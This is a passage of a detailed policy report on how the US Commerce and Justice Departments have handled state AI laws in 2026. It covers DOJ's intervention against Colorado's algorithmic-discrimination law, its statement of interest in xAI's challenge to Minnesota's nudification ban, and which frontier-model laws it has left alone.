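- **Forced changes to truthful outputs.** These are laws that require AI models to alter accurate answers. A state that made résumé-screening software raise some applicants' scores, whatever their qualifications, would be a fairly clear example. A state that made chatbots admit they are not human would not, because the admission is true.
- **Compelled disclosures.** These are laws that "may compel" AI companies to disclose or report information in a way that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution.

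The word "may" sets a low bar for disclosure laws, since Commerce can list one without concluding that it is unconstitutional. It could list California's SB 53, for instance, because the statute makes developers publish their safety frameworks, though a judge could still uphold that requirement.

Commerce may also name state laws that promote AI innovation. Naming them could help legislators, who would otherwise learn only which laws the administration opposes.

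The evaluation covers "existing" laws, and Trump did not tell Commerce to update it. Even if Commerce had published it on time, it would have missed every state law enacted after March 11, and spring is a busy season for legislatures. The advisers could point out these newer laws.

The evaluation probably falls to NTIA, the Commerce agency that runs the broadband program. Trump cited the statute on NTIA's functions as the authority for the evaluation, and NTIA officials have made most of the public statements about it. Their expertise is in telecommunications, so the Justice Department's lawyers would presumably want to do their own constitutional analysis before taking a referral to court.

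Two Republican members of Congress have tried to influence the review. Representatives Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, whose states' AI laws were obvious candidates for the list, urged Commerce to consider certain points as it began. Their letter, published by Evans's office, said Trump had told Commerce to examine the laws' effects on interstate commerce as well as their consistency with the First Amendment. Section 4 does not mention interstate commerce, though Trump complained about it elsewhere in the order.

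### Has Commerce published it?

The Commerce Department apparently has not released its evaluation of state AI laws. Six days before the deadline, S&P Global Market Intelligence reported that the evaluation would serve as a "road map" for the task force. On April 24, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that Commerce had neither completed nor announced it. Commerce did not respond to Axios' questions, and a White House official promised more progress in the coming weeks and months. The evaluation still had not been released on June 22, when Andy Jung wrote his commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, and no later announcement has surfaced.

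Officials have therefore not named any law as onerous or publicly referred one to the task force. Trump's order singles out only Colorado's law, and LawAI, a legal research institute, presumed that the Commerce Department would list it. In January, BakerHostetler's lawyers wrote on Mondaq that federal courts in Colorado, California and Texas might hear some of the early cases. These were outsiders' guesses, and Colorado has since replaced its law.

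The best official clue came on March 10 from Brooke Donilon, NTIA's chief of staff. She said the broadband restriction would target "a handful of states", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2026). She added that it would apply to "a law that directly impacts the development and success of AI", not to laws that affect AI only tangentially.

If Commerce followed Donilon's description, most state AI laws would be safe. Hayden found only 12 states with rules specific to companies that develop or deploy AI, and a "handful" suggests fewer. California's and New York's laws on frontier models would be natural candidates because they apply directly to developers. But Donilon was talking about broadband money, and Commerce could refer a law to the task force without calling it onerous.

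Officials have said more about the late broadband guidance than about the evaluation. On April 22, Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee that Commerce hoped to finish the guidance "over the next two months". Members of Congress then demanded it by June 22, in a letter published by Rep. McClain Delaney's office (2026), but that date also passed without the guidance.

In September, NTIA said it would address other uses of the money once it knew more about the cost of its new round of construction funding. Neenan says states could spend up to 97 days settling which homes and businesses qualify and another 90 on bidding. NTIA could then take 90 more to approve their plans. If every stage took its full time, bidding would end in about March 2027 and the approvals in June. Commerce could publish its evaluation sooner, because the order doesn't tie it to that schedule, but the broadband penalty might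 not matter until then.

No official has explained why the evaluation is late. Axios noted that the agencies had tough assignments and little time to produce policies that would stand up in court. Commerce may also have good reasons not to name any laws. Publishing the list would start the FCC's 90 days and reveal which states stood to lose money. House Democrats have called the funding condition "blatantly unlawful" and warned that it could tie up the broadband program in years of litigation.

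Choosing which laws to list would also be awkward for Commerce. Listing a Republican state's law would anger an ally, but sparing it while listing a similar law from a Democratic state would look partisan. Jung thought the administration had shifted its attention to Congress by June, which would make the evaluation less urgent.

### Can the task force act without a referral?

The task force can sue without a referral, because the order does not require one. Baker Botts thought otherwise, and suggested in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* that the task force had filed no lawsuits partly because the order "contemplates a sequenced process". That is a reasonable account of what Trump expected to happen, and waiting a few weeks for the evaluation would have been sensible.

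The department joined the case against Colorado's law without a referral on April 24, the same day that Axios reported the evaluation missing. Even if the order required a referral, Colorado could not have had the department removed from the case for lacking one, because outsiders cannot enforce the order.

The intervention was easy to overlook. In June, ABC News published an Associated Press report, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), which said the White House had given no indication that it would go to court against a state's AI law. That is correct only if joining a company's lawsuit does not count as going to court.

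A published evaluation from the Commerce Department would have compared laws from different states and might have given reasons for preferring one target to another. Without it, states and companies learn of the Justice Department's choice when it files something in court.

### Are there published criteria?

The task force does not appear to have published any criteria for choosing laws, a docket of laws under review or a procedure for complaints. The January memo contains none of these, and Bondi did not explain what makes a law "warrant challenge". When S&P asked about the task force in March, the Justice Department referred it to the memo.

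The public has only officials' general assurances about how laws will be chosen. Sacks promised to go after the most onerous laws. The White House said it would not target state laws that seek to prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to ABC News. Those categories are loose, and the Justice Department opposed Colorado's original statute even though it was titled "Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence".

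There are decent reasons for secrecy. Lawyers seldom announce whom they are considering suing, because the other side would start preparing its defense. Publishing detailed criteria would also let a legislature write a law that narrowly avoided them.

But the administration would often want states to avoid the criteria. If the department said, for instance, that it would not challenge a disclosure law that exempts small companies and trade secrets, some states would add those exemptions, which might change more laws than litigation could. White House officials have instead called state legislators about particular bills, which Axios described as an "ad-hoc, whack-a-mole approach".

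A company with a complaint can write to the Civil Division, to Commerce or to a White House adviser, but none has to reply. Raising a complaint this way will be much easier for large companies with lobbyists in Washington than for the start-ups whose costs Trump cited as a reason for the order.

### What would shape the choice in practice?

With no criteria to go by, outsiders have to work from the department's conduct and from the way lawsuits operate.

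| Factor | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| A company's lawsuit | xAI sued first in both Colorado and Minnesota | The department prefers cases that a company has already started |
| The law's effective date | The department acted 67 days before Colorado's law was due to take effect | A close deadline makes a law a higher priority |
| Strength of the claim | Bondi listed legal grounds but did not rank laws by the chance of winning | The department's lawyers want to start with the easier cases |
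| The court | No official statement | Earlier rulings in the region count for or against a case |
| Politics | Trump named Colorado's law, and the White House promised to spare some kinds of law | Republican states are more likely to get a phone call than a lawsuit |

**A company's lawsuit** is probably the most important factor, because it spares the department most of the trouble over standing and much of the work, but it also means the company picks the target. xAI sued Colorado on April 9 and the department joined 15 days later, so it is hard to tell whether the department would have chosen that law on its own. Trump criticized the law in his order, which suggests that it might have.

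**The effective date** matters because a preliminary injunction is meant to prevent imminent harm. If the bookkeeping law took effect in two years, a judge could reasonably say that there was no emergency and that the legislature might still amend it. If it had been in force for a year, companies would already have hired their testers, and the department would have to explain why it had waited. The best time to ask for an injunction is usually a few months before the law takes effect. By this reasoning, SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a less convenient target than a new law that will soon take effect.

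**The court** largely depends on which state law is challenged. The department would normally sue a state's officials in a federal court in that state. If it joins a company's case, it litigates in the court the company chose. In California, a challenge to SB 53 would have better prospects if a company brought it and the department supported it, because of the regional appeals court's earlier rulings on compelled disclosures and on the government's right to sue.

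**The strength of the claim** matters beyond one state. A ruling from that appeals court binds federal trial courts in nine western states, including Oregon and Washington, which both have new chatbot laws. Losing a weak case against California there could make the department's later cases against those two states harder. A cautious lawyer would start with a law that had an unusual defect, such as different rules for out-of-state companies, even if other laws cost the industry more.

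Politics could favor a different choice. A lawsuit against a prominent Democratic state would please the administration's supporters even if the claim were weak, while a strong claim against a Republican state could lose the administration votes for a federal statute. Colorado and Minnesota both had Democratic governors when the department acted. But two cases are too few to establish a preference, especially since xAI had picked both states first.

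## Why did the department join the case against Colorado's law?

On April 24, 2026, the department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, arguing that the state's AI law pushed companies to discriminate by race and sex. This was the administration's first move in court to limit state regulation of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Trump had already criticized the law in his order, and xAI's suit let the department challenge it quickly and with few resources. No judge has ruled on the argument, and Colorado replaced the law within three weeks.

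### What did Senate Bill 24-205 require?

The 2024 statute dealt with "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make a "consequential decision" about a person or are a substantial factor in one. Such decisions concern education, jobs, finance, government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. A general chatbot could qualify if people used it that way. In xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company called its own chatbot, Grok, high-risk because recruiters can screen résumés with it. (A company would normally avoid that label, but xAI needed it to show that the law applied to it.)

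Developers, who build the systems, and deployers, who use them, had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". Developers also had to tell deployers and the public how they tested for it, and tell the state attorney general about any that had happened or was reasonably likely to happen. Deployers had to adopt a risk-management policy, assess each system's effects every year and notify people when it was used to help make decisions about them.

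The legislature defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors an individual or group" because of a characteristic such as age, race, sex, disability or religion. The word "impact" extended the definition to what lawyers call disparate impact, in which a system disadvantages a group even though nobody designed it to discriminate. For instance, résumé software that marks down gaps in employment might reject more women than men without using sex as a factor.

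Colorado's law made an exception for AI that companies use to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

A violation counted as an unfair trade practice and could cost a company $20,000. Only the state attorney general, Phil Weiser, could enforce the law.

Colorado's own leaders disliked the law. Governor Jared Polis signed it with "reservations", and Weiser called it "really problematic" in August 2025. In a special session that month, the legislature postponed the law's start date to June 30, 2026, but did not change its substance.

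### From xAI's lawsuit to a new law

xAI sued Weiser in federal court in Denver on April 9, 2026. The department asked to intervene on April 24, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. That made the United States a party with its own complaint. A statement of interest, which the department later filed in Minnesota, would not have done so.

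Colorado did not oppose the intervention and could not have blocked it. Domenico explained that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gave the United States an "unconditional right" to join, because xAI had made an equal protection claim and Blanche, then acting attorney general, had certified that the case was of public importance.

All three parties then asked the court to pause the case. Weiser did not intend to write rules under the law until the legislature had finished its session, or to enforce the law until he had finished the rules, according to the motion quoted by StateScoop. He was therefore promising little that he had not already planned. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the pause on April 27, on these terms:

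- Weiser may not investigate or penalize any violation that occurs before the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, or in the 14 days after the ruling.
- The same protection covers any law passed in the 2026 session to replace or amend the original.
- xAI must file its request within 28 days after Weiser adopts final rules.

Chung approved the pause because the parties agreed to it and it would save them the cost of litigating. He did not find that the law was probably invalid. As worded, his order protects every company from enforcement, although Jenner & Block described the pause as a promise not to enforce the law against xAI. The order also appears to protect companies permanently for what they do during the pause, even if xAI eventually loses.

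With two weeks left in the session, nobody had introduced a bill to rewrite the law. State Representative Brianna Titone, who co-sponsored the 2024 statute, told Bloomberg Government that this was "par for the course" and predicted a rewrite before June 30. Polis signed one, SB 26-189, on May 14.

| | 2024 law (SB 24-205) | Replacement (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in it | Automated tools that "materially influence" such a decision |
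| Duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Reasonable care | Dropped |
| Risk-management programs and impact assessments | Required of deployers | Dropped |
| What people are told | That a system is used, and the main reasons for an unfavorable decision | That a system is used, and a plain-language description of an unfavorable decision and the system's role in it |
| Start date | June 30, 2026, but never took effect | January 1, 2027 |

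Companies may still be liable for discrimination under other laws. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the replacement law voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a company's discriminatory use of these tools.

The department deserves only a little of the credit for the rewrite. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) attributed it partly to pressure from the administration. But in March, before xAI sued, Polis had published a proposal to remove the bias audits and detailed mitigation plans. The pause also removed the June 30 deadline, which had been legislators' best reason to hurry.

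Weiser published draft rules for the new law on August 11 and a revised draft on October 6. He must adopt final rules before January 1, 2027. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce complained that businesses would see the final rules only shortly before the law takes effect (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). If Weiser adopted the rules on December 20, xAI would have until January 17 to ask for an injunction. By that date the law would be in effect, but Weiser could not yet enforce it.

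The case was still open in mid-November. The docket, last updated on November 16, listed no request for an injunction and no answer from Colorado. Its latest entry concerned a lawyer's withdrawal in October.

### How could an anti-discrimination law violate equal protection?

The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment bars a state from treating people differently by race or sex without a strong justification. The clause binds governments, not private companies, so the department had to argue that Colorado was responsible for discrimination that companies would carry out. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) summarizes the department's two claims.

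The first claim is that Colorado compelled companies to discriminate. The department reasoned as follows:

1. The law covers disparities that nobody intended, so a company can be liable on "statistics alone".
2. Deployers must look for these disparities and correct them "without any judicial finding of unlawfulness".
3. The safest course is to adjust the system until the groups come out even. In the department's words, "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".
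4. Where places are limited, as in hiring or university admissions, helping some people because of their race or sex means turning others away for the same reason.
5. Companies would do this to avoid the state's penalties, so Colorado is in effect requiring it, without the justification the Constitution demands.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and an employer's software recommends 60 of the men and 40 of the women for interviews. The employer fears a penalty, so it sets the software to recommend 50 of each, and ten men lose their interviews because of their sex.

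In its other claim, the department argued that Colorado's diversity exception authorized companies to favor some groups deliberately, again without a sufficient justification.

### What could Colorado say in reply?

Colorado has not replied in court because the pause suspended its June 12 deadline for an answer. Mekelburg reports in *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* that Weiser's office declined to comment on the day of the intervention.

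The state would have a good answer to the compulsion claim, because the definition covered only "unlawful" differences. On Bullock's reading, the duty therefore went no further than other laws. Under federal employment law, a 60–40 split is not illegal in itself. The employer can defend the software by showing that it measures something the job requires, unless a less discriminatory alternative would work as well. The Supreme Court held similarly in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015) that a statistical gap is not enough to support a housing discrimination claim unless the defendant's policy caused it.

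An employer can also often reduce a disparity without treating anyone differently by sex. If the 60–40 split came from marking people down for gaps in employment, the employer could drop that factor for everyone. The results might still be uneven, but the law required reasonable care, not equal numbers. It presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it met the law's other requirements, such as the assessments.

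The department's worry is still fair in practice. Companies cannot know in advance which gaps between groups a judge would find unlawful, and a cautious company might equalize its results across groups to be safe. The Supreme Court acknowledged in the housing case that fear of liability could lead to quotas. Six years earlier, in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), it had ruled against a city that threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than minority candidates. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that the courts would one day have to decide whether disparate-impact rules are compatible with equal protection.

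They have not decided it, and Colorado's law would be an awkward place to start because the department's reasoning applies just as well to federal employment law, which has prohibited some unintended disparities for more than fifty years. A trial judge would probably prefer to decide the case on narrower grounds if possible.

The claim about the diversity exception has more support in recent case law, because the Supreme Court rejected diversity as a reason for racial preferences in college admissions in 2023. Colorado could answer that its exception covered widening the pool of people considered, for example by advertising a job at more colleges, but not choosing among them. Federal bans on discrimination would also have continued to apply. But even if this claim succeeded, it would do little for AI companies, because a judge could strike out the exception and leave the rest of the law in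 place, which would make the law stricter.

The new statute has weakened both claims. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that it contains no affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, so companies have much less reason to calibrate anything, and an exception from that duty has little left to authorize. Courts normally dismiss challenges to laws that a state has repealed. To continue, the department would probably have to rewrite its complaint and explain how telling a rejected applicant about the software denies anyone equal protection. (The FTC's July proposal still cited the 2024 law, as Stateline noticed.)

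### How does this differ from xAI's own case?

xAI's main argument is about free speech. It regards Grok's answers as its own expression, and says the law would have forced it to retrain or constrain the model until Grok promoted Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. It brought six constitutional claims in all, equal protection among them.

The department made only the equal protection argument. Bloomberg Government reported that xAI and the department both relied on the First Amendment, but the department's complaint contains no such claim.

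The two theories would help different companies. If a court accepted xAI's view of speech, developers could use it against many rules about what their models produce or what they must disclose. The department's theory is not specific to AI. It would help a bank that scored loan applicants with a simple formula, but not a developer challenging California's SB 53, because publishing a safety framework does not involve treating anyone differently by race or sex.

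The department also did not use the first two grounds in Bondi's January memo, interstate commerce and preemption by federal regulations. The department could have made a commerce claim because, as xAI pointed out, the law protected Colorado residents wherever a company used the AI. This meant the law could reach an employer in Texas that rejected an applicant from Denver. A preemption claim was less promising because no federal regulation of AI hiring or lending tools clearly conflicted with Colorado's law. The department's entire case therefore falls under the memo's catch-all for laws that are "otherwise unlawful".

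The department's lawyers warned that the law endangered the country's position as "the global AI leader" and would weigh most heavily on small businesses and start-ups, as reported in KUNC's *Justice Department joins Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). These policy concerns show why the administration wanted the law gone, but neither would make it unconstitutional.

### Who in the department worked on it?

The docket lists three lawyers for the United States, Greta Gieseke, Eric Sell and Joshua Zuckerman, but not their divisions. In the Department of Justice announcement, the heads of two divisions explained the case differently. Harmeet Dhillon of the Civil Rights Division attacked "woke DEI ideology" (DEI refers to diversity, equity and inclusion programs). Brett Shumate of the Civil Division talked mostly about the AI race and about national and economic security.

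Bondi had named only Shumate's division in the memo, but this claim naturally belonged with Dhillon's Civil Rights Division, which enforces the federal civil rights laws. The department used one of those laws to enter the case. The legal theory seems to have affected the staffing more than Bondi's list did, since a commerce claim would have given Dhillon's lawyers much less to do.

Her division also had its own reason to want the case. In April 2025 Trump had made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, in AI and elsewhere. Barnes & Thornburg observed that a win in Colorado could limit the power of other states, and even of federal agencies, to require demographic balancing in AI systems. The department was pursuing this policy alongside the one on AI, and the equal protection claim fits the disparate-impact policy better.

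Blanche's certificate is the clearest sign that the department's leadership was involved. As acting attorney general, he also chaired the task force, unless he had designated someone else. But the 1964 act would have required a certificate from the attorney general even without a task force.

In its complaint, the department cited the policy in Trump's order, so it is fair to call the intervention a result of the order, as Squire Patton Boggs did. The department did not credit the task force in the complaint or the announcement.

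### Why this law?

Trump's criticism made Colorado's law a target, but the department seems to have acted when it did because xAI sued. The task force had existed for three months by then, and the department had not brought its own case against the law. The 1964 act probably explains much of the wait, because it let the department join an equal protection case but not start one.

Colorado was also an easy opponent. xAI could fill the opening pages of its complaint with criticism of the law from Polis, who had signed it, and Weiser, who would have to defend it. Both wanted the legislature to change the law, so neither had much reason to spend money on a long defense of the old version.

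The department risked very little by joining. xAI had already filed a 75-page complaint, the department added 19 pages, and the parties agreed to a pause three days later. But the quick agreement produced no ruling that the department's lawyers could cite against another state.

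## Which other state laws has the department opposed, and which has it left alone?

Besides Colorado's law, the department has opposed one state AI law in court, Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, though its brief did not ask the judge to block the ban. The United States does not appear to have filed its own lawsuit against any state AI law by early December 2026, and it seems to have left alone the best-known laws on frontier models, in California and New York.

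### What did Minnesota ban?

Minnesota was the first state to ban outright nudification tools, which make fake nudes of real people, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. Most other laws on fake nudes punish the people who make the images, not the companies that supply the tools, according to Levy and Ortutay's *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI 'nudification' tech* (2026).

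Minnesota's law began as House File 1606. The April text (Minnesota House of Representatives, *H.F. No. 1606*, 2026) bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software from letting users nudify an image or doing it for them. An altered image counts as nudified if it shows an "intimate part" that the original did not, and looks real enough that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to the person pictured. Intimate parts include the inner thigh and the breast.

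The law exempts software that requires real skill from the user. It therefore covers the maker of a one-click app for fake nudes, but not the maker of an ordinary photo editor if a user needs an afternoon and some artistic talent to produce one with it. The department treated the law as a state AI law, although the April text never uses the words "artificial intelligence" and it is mainly this exemption that limits the law to AI.

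The state attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. People shown in the images can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages, according to the text published by the Minnesota Legislature.

The House passed the bill 132–1 and the Senate 65–0, according to *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. Legislators had heard from three women after a man they trusted nudified photos of them and dozens of others. They had also received an estimate that an AI tool on a prominent social media site produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 of children. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) identifies the tool as xAI's Grok and attributes the estimate to the Center for Countering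 Digital Hate, an advocacy group. Governor Tim Walz, a Democrat, signed the bill on May 7, 2026, and it took effect on August 1.

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27. The company did not contest the state's interest in stopping people from distributing fake nudes of others without their consent. It argued that the law violates the First Amendment by going much further. The law makes no exception for consent, art or parody, and it applies whether or not a company knew what a user was doing. Companies that try in good faith to prevent such images get no protection either. "The state would punish xAI for allowing a user to nudify themselves," its lawyer, Robert Dunn, told the court.

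Minnesota answered that xAI's terms of service, which already forbid this use of Grok, work only after someone has made an image and someone else has found and reported it. The state also argued that any free speech rights belong to Grok's users and that xAI cannot sue on their behalf, according to MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026).

### What did the department argue?

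The department filed its statement of interest on August 18, the day before the hearing on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. Most of the statement compared HF 1606 with federal laws against the same kind of abuse, mainly the PROTECT Act and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in 2025. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* gives the fullest account of the differences the department listed.

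| | Federal law, as the department described it | HF 1606 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Applies to people who act knowingly | Applies whatever the company knew |
| Consent | Protects adults who did not consent | Applies even when adults make images of themselves |
| Matters of public concern | Exempt | Not exempt |
| Body parts | Would not cover a fake image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool | Could cover it, because "breast" is on the list |
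| What a platform must do | Remove a reported image within 48 hours | Prevent users from making the image |

None of these differences alone makes Minnesota's law invalid. A state may usually be stricter than Congress, and a company can comply with both state and federal law by preventing the images and removing any that still appear. The differences better support xAI's free speech claim, because a state that restricts speech based on its content usually has to do so narrowly, and the federal laws suggest that Minnesota could have written a narrower ban.

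Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what other people post, is the federal law that might preempt HF 1606. The bill's April text says it does not alter those protections. Section 230 may not help xAI much anyway, since Grok generates the images itself.

The department also made a policy argument, citing Trump's order. It called for one national standard instead of "50 discordant state ones" and warned states against "excessive measures that hinder American national and economic security". It is hard to see how a ban on fake nudes endangers national security. A better argument would have focused on the financial risk to developers. No developer can guarantee that users will never get around its filters, so a penalty of up to $500,000 per use might lead a company to withdraw lawful image editing from the state as well. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification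 app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that xAI told the court it would suspend features for Minnesota users for fear of fines.

### Why file only a statement?

Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI's Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* noted that the department did not explicitly ask the judge to grant xAI's injunction. Formally, the department only told the court what it thought of the law, but its statement can reasonably be called support for xAI because everything in it helps the company.

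The department committed itself to much less in Minnesota than in Colorado, where it filed a complaint asking a court to rule the state's law unconstitutional. A party to a lawsuit has to prove its claims, answer the other side's motions and abide by the judgment. In Minnesota the department made no claim that a judge could reject, and it can drop the matter without anyone's permission.

The department may have had little choice about the form of its involvement. The civil rights provision that gave it an automatic right to join the Colorado case covers equal protection claims, but xAI's case against Minnesota is about free speech. The department could have asked for permission to intervene from the judge, who could have refused.

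The department had another reason for caution. It prosecutes people for the same abuse, so asking a judge to block a ban on the tools would have been awkward. One of those prosecuted was a Minnesota school district employee who used AI to make sexual images of children in his care, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

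### What have the courts decided?

Judge Donovan Frank refused to stop the law on July 31, the day before it took effect. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), he wrote that xAI had asked for emergency relief nearly three months after the governor signed the bill and only three days before the start date. The delay suggested that the harm was "not immediate". (xAI had sued Colorado 82 days before that state's law was due to take effect, so it knew how to be early.)

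On September 4 Frank also denied the preliminary injunction, for two reasons:

- **Harm.** xAI had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. If it had truly feared such harm, he wrote, it would have sued sooner.
- **The public interest.** The balance "tips steeply in favor of the State", which had passed the law almost unanimously to prevent harm that nobody disputed. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes both passages.

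Frank called the constitutional issues "complex" and put off deciding whether the law violates the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). The department's comparison with federal law did not matter at this stage because it could not excuse xAI's delay. The law had some effect even before the ruling, since xAI had already changed Grok in Minnesota, as Ticong reported in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (2026).

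xAI appealed and asked Frank to suspend the law in the meantime. He refused, Miller reported in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal* (2026) on September 9. The company then put the same request to the federal appeals court for the region, the Eighth Circuit, which granted it on October 2. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported that the law is on hold for now. xAI's original motion asked the court to bar enforcement only against xAI, so other companies should not assume that the order protects them.

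The appeals court gave no reasons in its one-sentence order, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The order is encouraging for xAI, because judges who grant such requests usually think the appeal has a fair chance. But nobody outside the court knows whether the free speech argument persuaded the judges, whether they disagreed with Frank about the delay, or whether they gave any weight to the department's views. No federal brief in the appeal has surfaced.

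### Does the filing break the promise on child safety?

It does not violate the order, because Trump's exemption for child safety applies only to the federal statute he wanted his advisers to draft. But Sacks and the White House had both promised to spare laws that protect children.

The department responds that it shares Minnesota's goal and objects only to how the legislature wrote the law. This response has some merit, because HF 1606 protects adults as well as children, and the department's objections about consent and satire mostly concern images of adults. A ban limited to images of minors would have avoided most of those objections.

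Some of these objections also come from groups with no stake in xAI. Klasfeld reported that the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, and the Minnesota branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had concerns about the law's reach. ACLU of Minnesota's *HF 1606* (2026) listed the branch's position in February as support, so the branch may have been divided or changed its mind.

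Klasfeld asked whether the department was protecting national security or "doing a favor for a powerful Trump ally", since Elon Musk is Trump's biggest donor. Three weeks before the department got involved, Ellison responded to xAI's lawsuit by saying that AI policy offered "plenty of worthy debates" but that this was not one of them.

The department's objections to the law's drafting are reasonable, but it did not have to raise them. It had no claim in the case, the company already had capable lawyers, and Minnesota had defended the law largely as protection for children. Anyone who relied on Sacks's assurance would have expected the department to stay out of the case.

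### Has the United States sued a state over an AI law?

The department's known filings against state AI laws are the Colorado intervention and the Minnesota statement. It has also sided with AI companies in two cases that do not involve a state AI law, though people sometimes count these as part of the same campaign.

| First filing in 2026 | Case | What the department filed | Against a state AI law? |
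|---|---|---|---|
| April 24 | xAI v. Weiser, Colorado | A complaint as an intervenor | Yes |
| June 15 | NAACP v. X.AI, Mississippi | A motion to intervene and dismiss, then a complaint on October 23 | No, the suit enforces the federal Clean Air Act |
| August 18 | X.AI v. Ellison, Minnesota | A statement of interest | Yes, but without asking the judge to block it |
| Early September | OpenAI copyright cases, New York | A statement of interest | No, copyright is federal law |

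In the Mississippi case, the NAACP, a civil rights organization, accuses xAI of powering a data center with dozens of unpermitted gas turbines. The department asked the court to dismiss the suit because the data center is "critical to the economy" and the military (Daly and Condon, 2026, *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit*). It also pointed out that permits were up to Mississippi, which had decided that xAI did not need one. In October the department asked the judge to declare that a private group cannot pursue such a case over the government's objection (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines*).

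Stanley Woodward, the task force's vice chair, signed the Minnesota statement, but he also signed the October complaint in Mississippi and spoke for the department there in June. His signature in Minnesota is therefore weaker evidence of task force work, since he seems to take an interest in xAI's lawsuits whether or not they involve a state AI law.

The copyright statement supports OpenAI, which authors and publishers are suing for training its models on their work. In the 19-page filing, the department argued that training is fair use and that the country has a "strong interest" in a competitive AI industry, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026). Lowenstein Sandler, in *U.S. Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, thought this was the federal government's first direct involvement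 in the copyright cases over AI training. The department has therefore helped a company other than Musk's, although three of the four known interventions and statements were for xAI.

The department has been willing to sue states over other issues. Its lawsuits over in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants have targeted more than two dozen state laws, according to Law360's *DOJ Sues DC, 3 More States Over Immigrant In-State Tuition*. It has also sued over firearms, according to CBS News' *Justice Department sues Virginia, California over gun laws*.

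The most useful comparison is Minnesota's ban on prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of future events. The legislature passed it the same spring, and it was also due to start on August 1. The United States sued on May 19, more than two months before that date. Requests for an injunction followed, including one from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (Jackson and Aguiar 2026, *AG Watch*). The commission regulates some of these markets under an act of Congress, so the government had a preemption argument and an interest of its own to defend. It had neither against the nudification ban. The lack of a federal AI statute probably explains the missing lawsuits better than a lack of will or staff.

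### Which prominent laws has it left alone?

Four laws matter most here, because they apply to large AI developers or to AI companies generally.

| Law | What it requires | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar duties for large developers, with 72 hours to report a safety incident | January 1, 2027 |
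| Texas, Responsible AI Governance Act | Nobody may develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm or crime, among other things | January 1, 2026 |
| California, AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI publish a summary of their training data, including whether any of it is under copyright | January 1, 2026 |

Trump did not name any of the four in his order. The closest thing to an official comment came in March, when NTIA's Brooke Donilon described the laws the broadband penalty would target. Her description fits AB 2013 and the two frontier-model laws fairly well, but she did not name any of them.

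The department probably won't challenge the Texas law. Republicans control the state, and its legislature avoided the feature of Colorado's law that the department attacked. Under the Texas law, unequal results for different groups are not enough on their own to prove an intent to discriminate. The state attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

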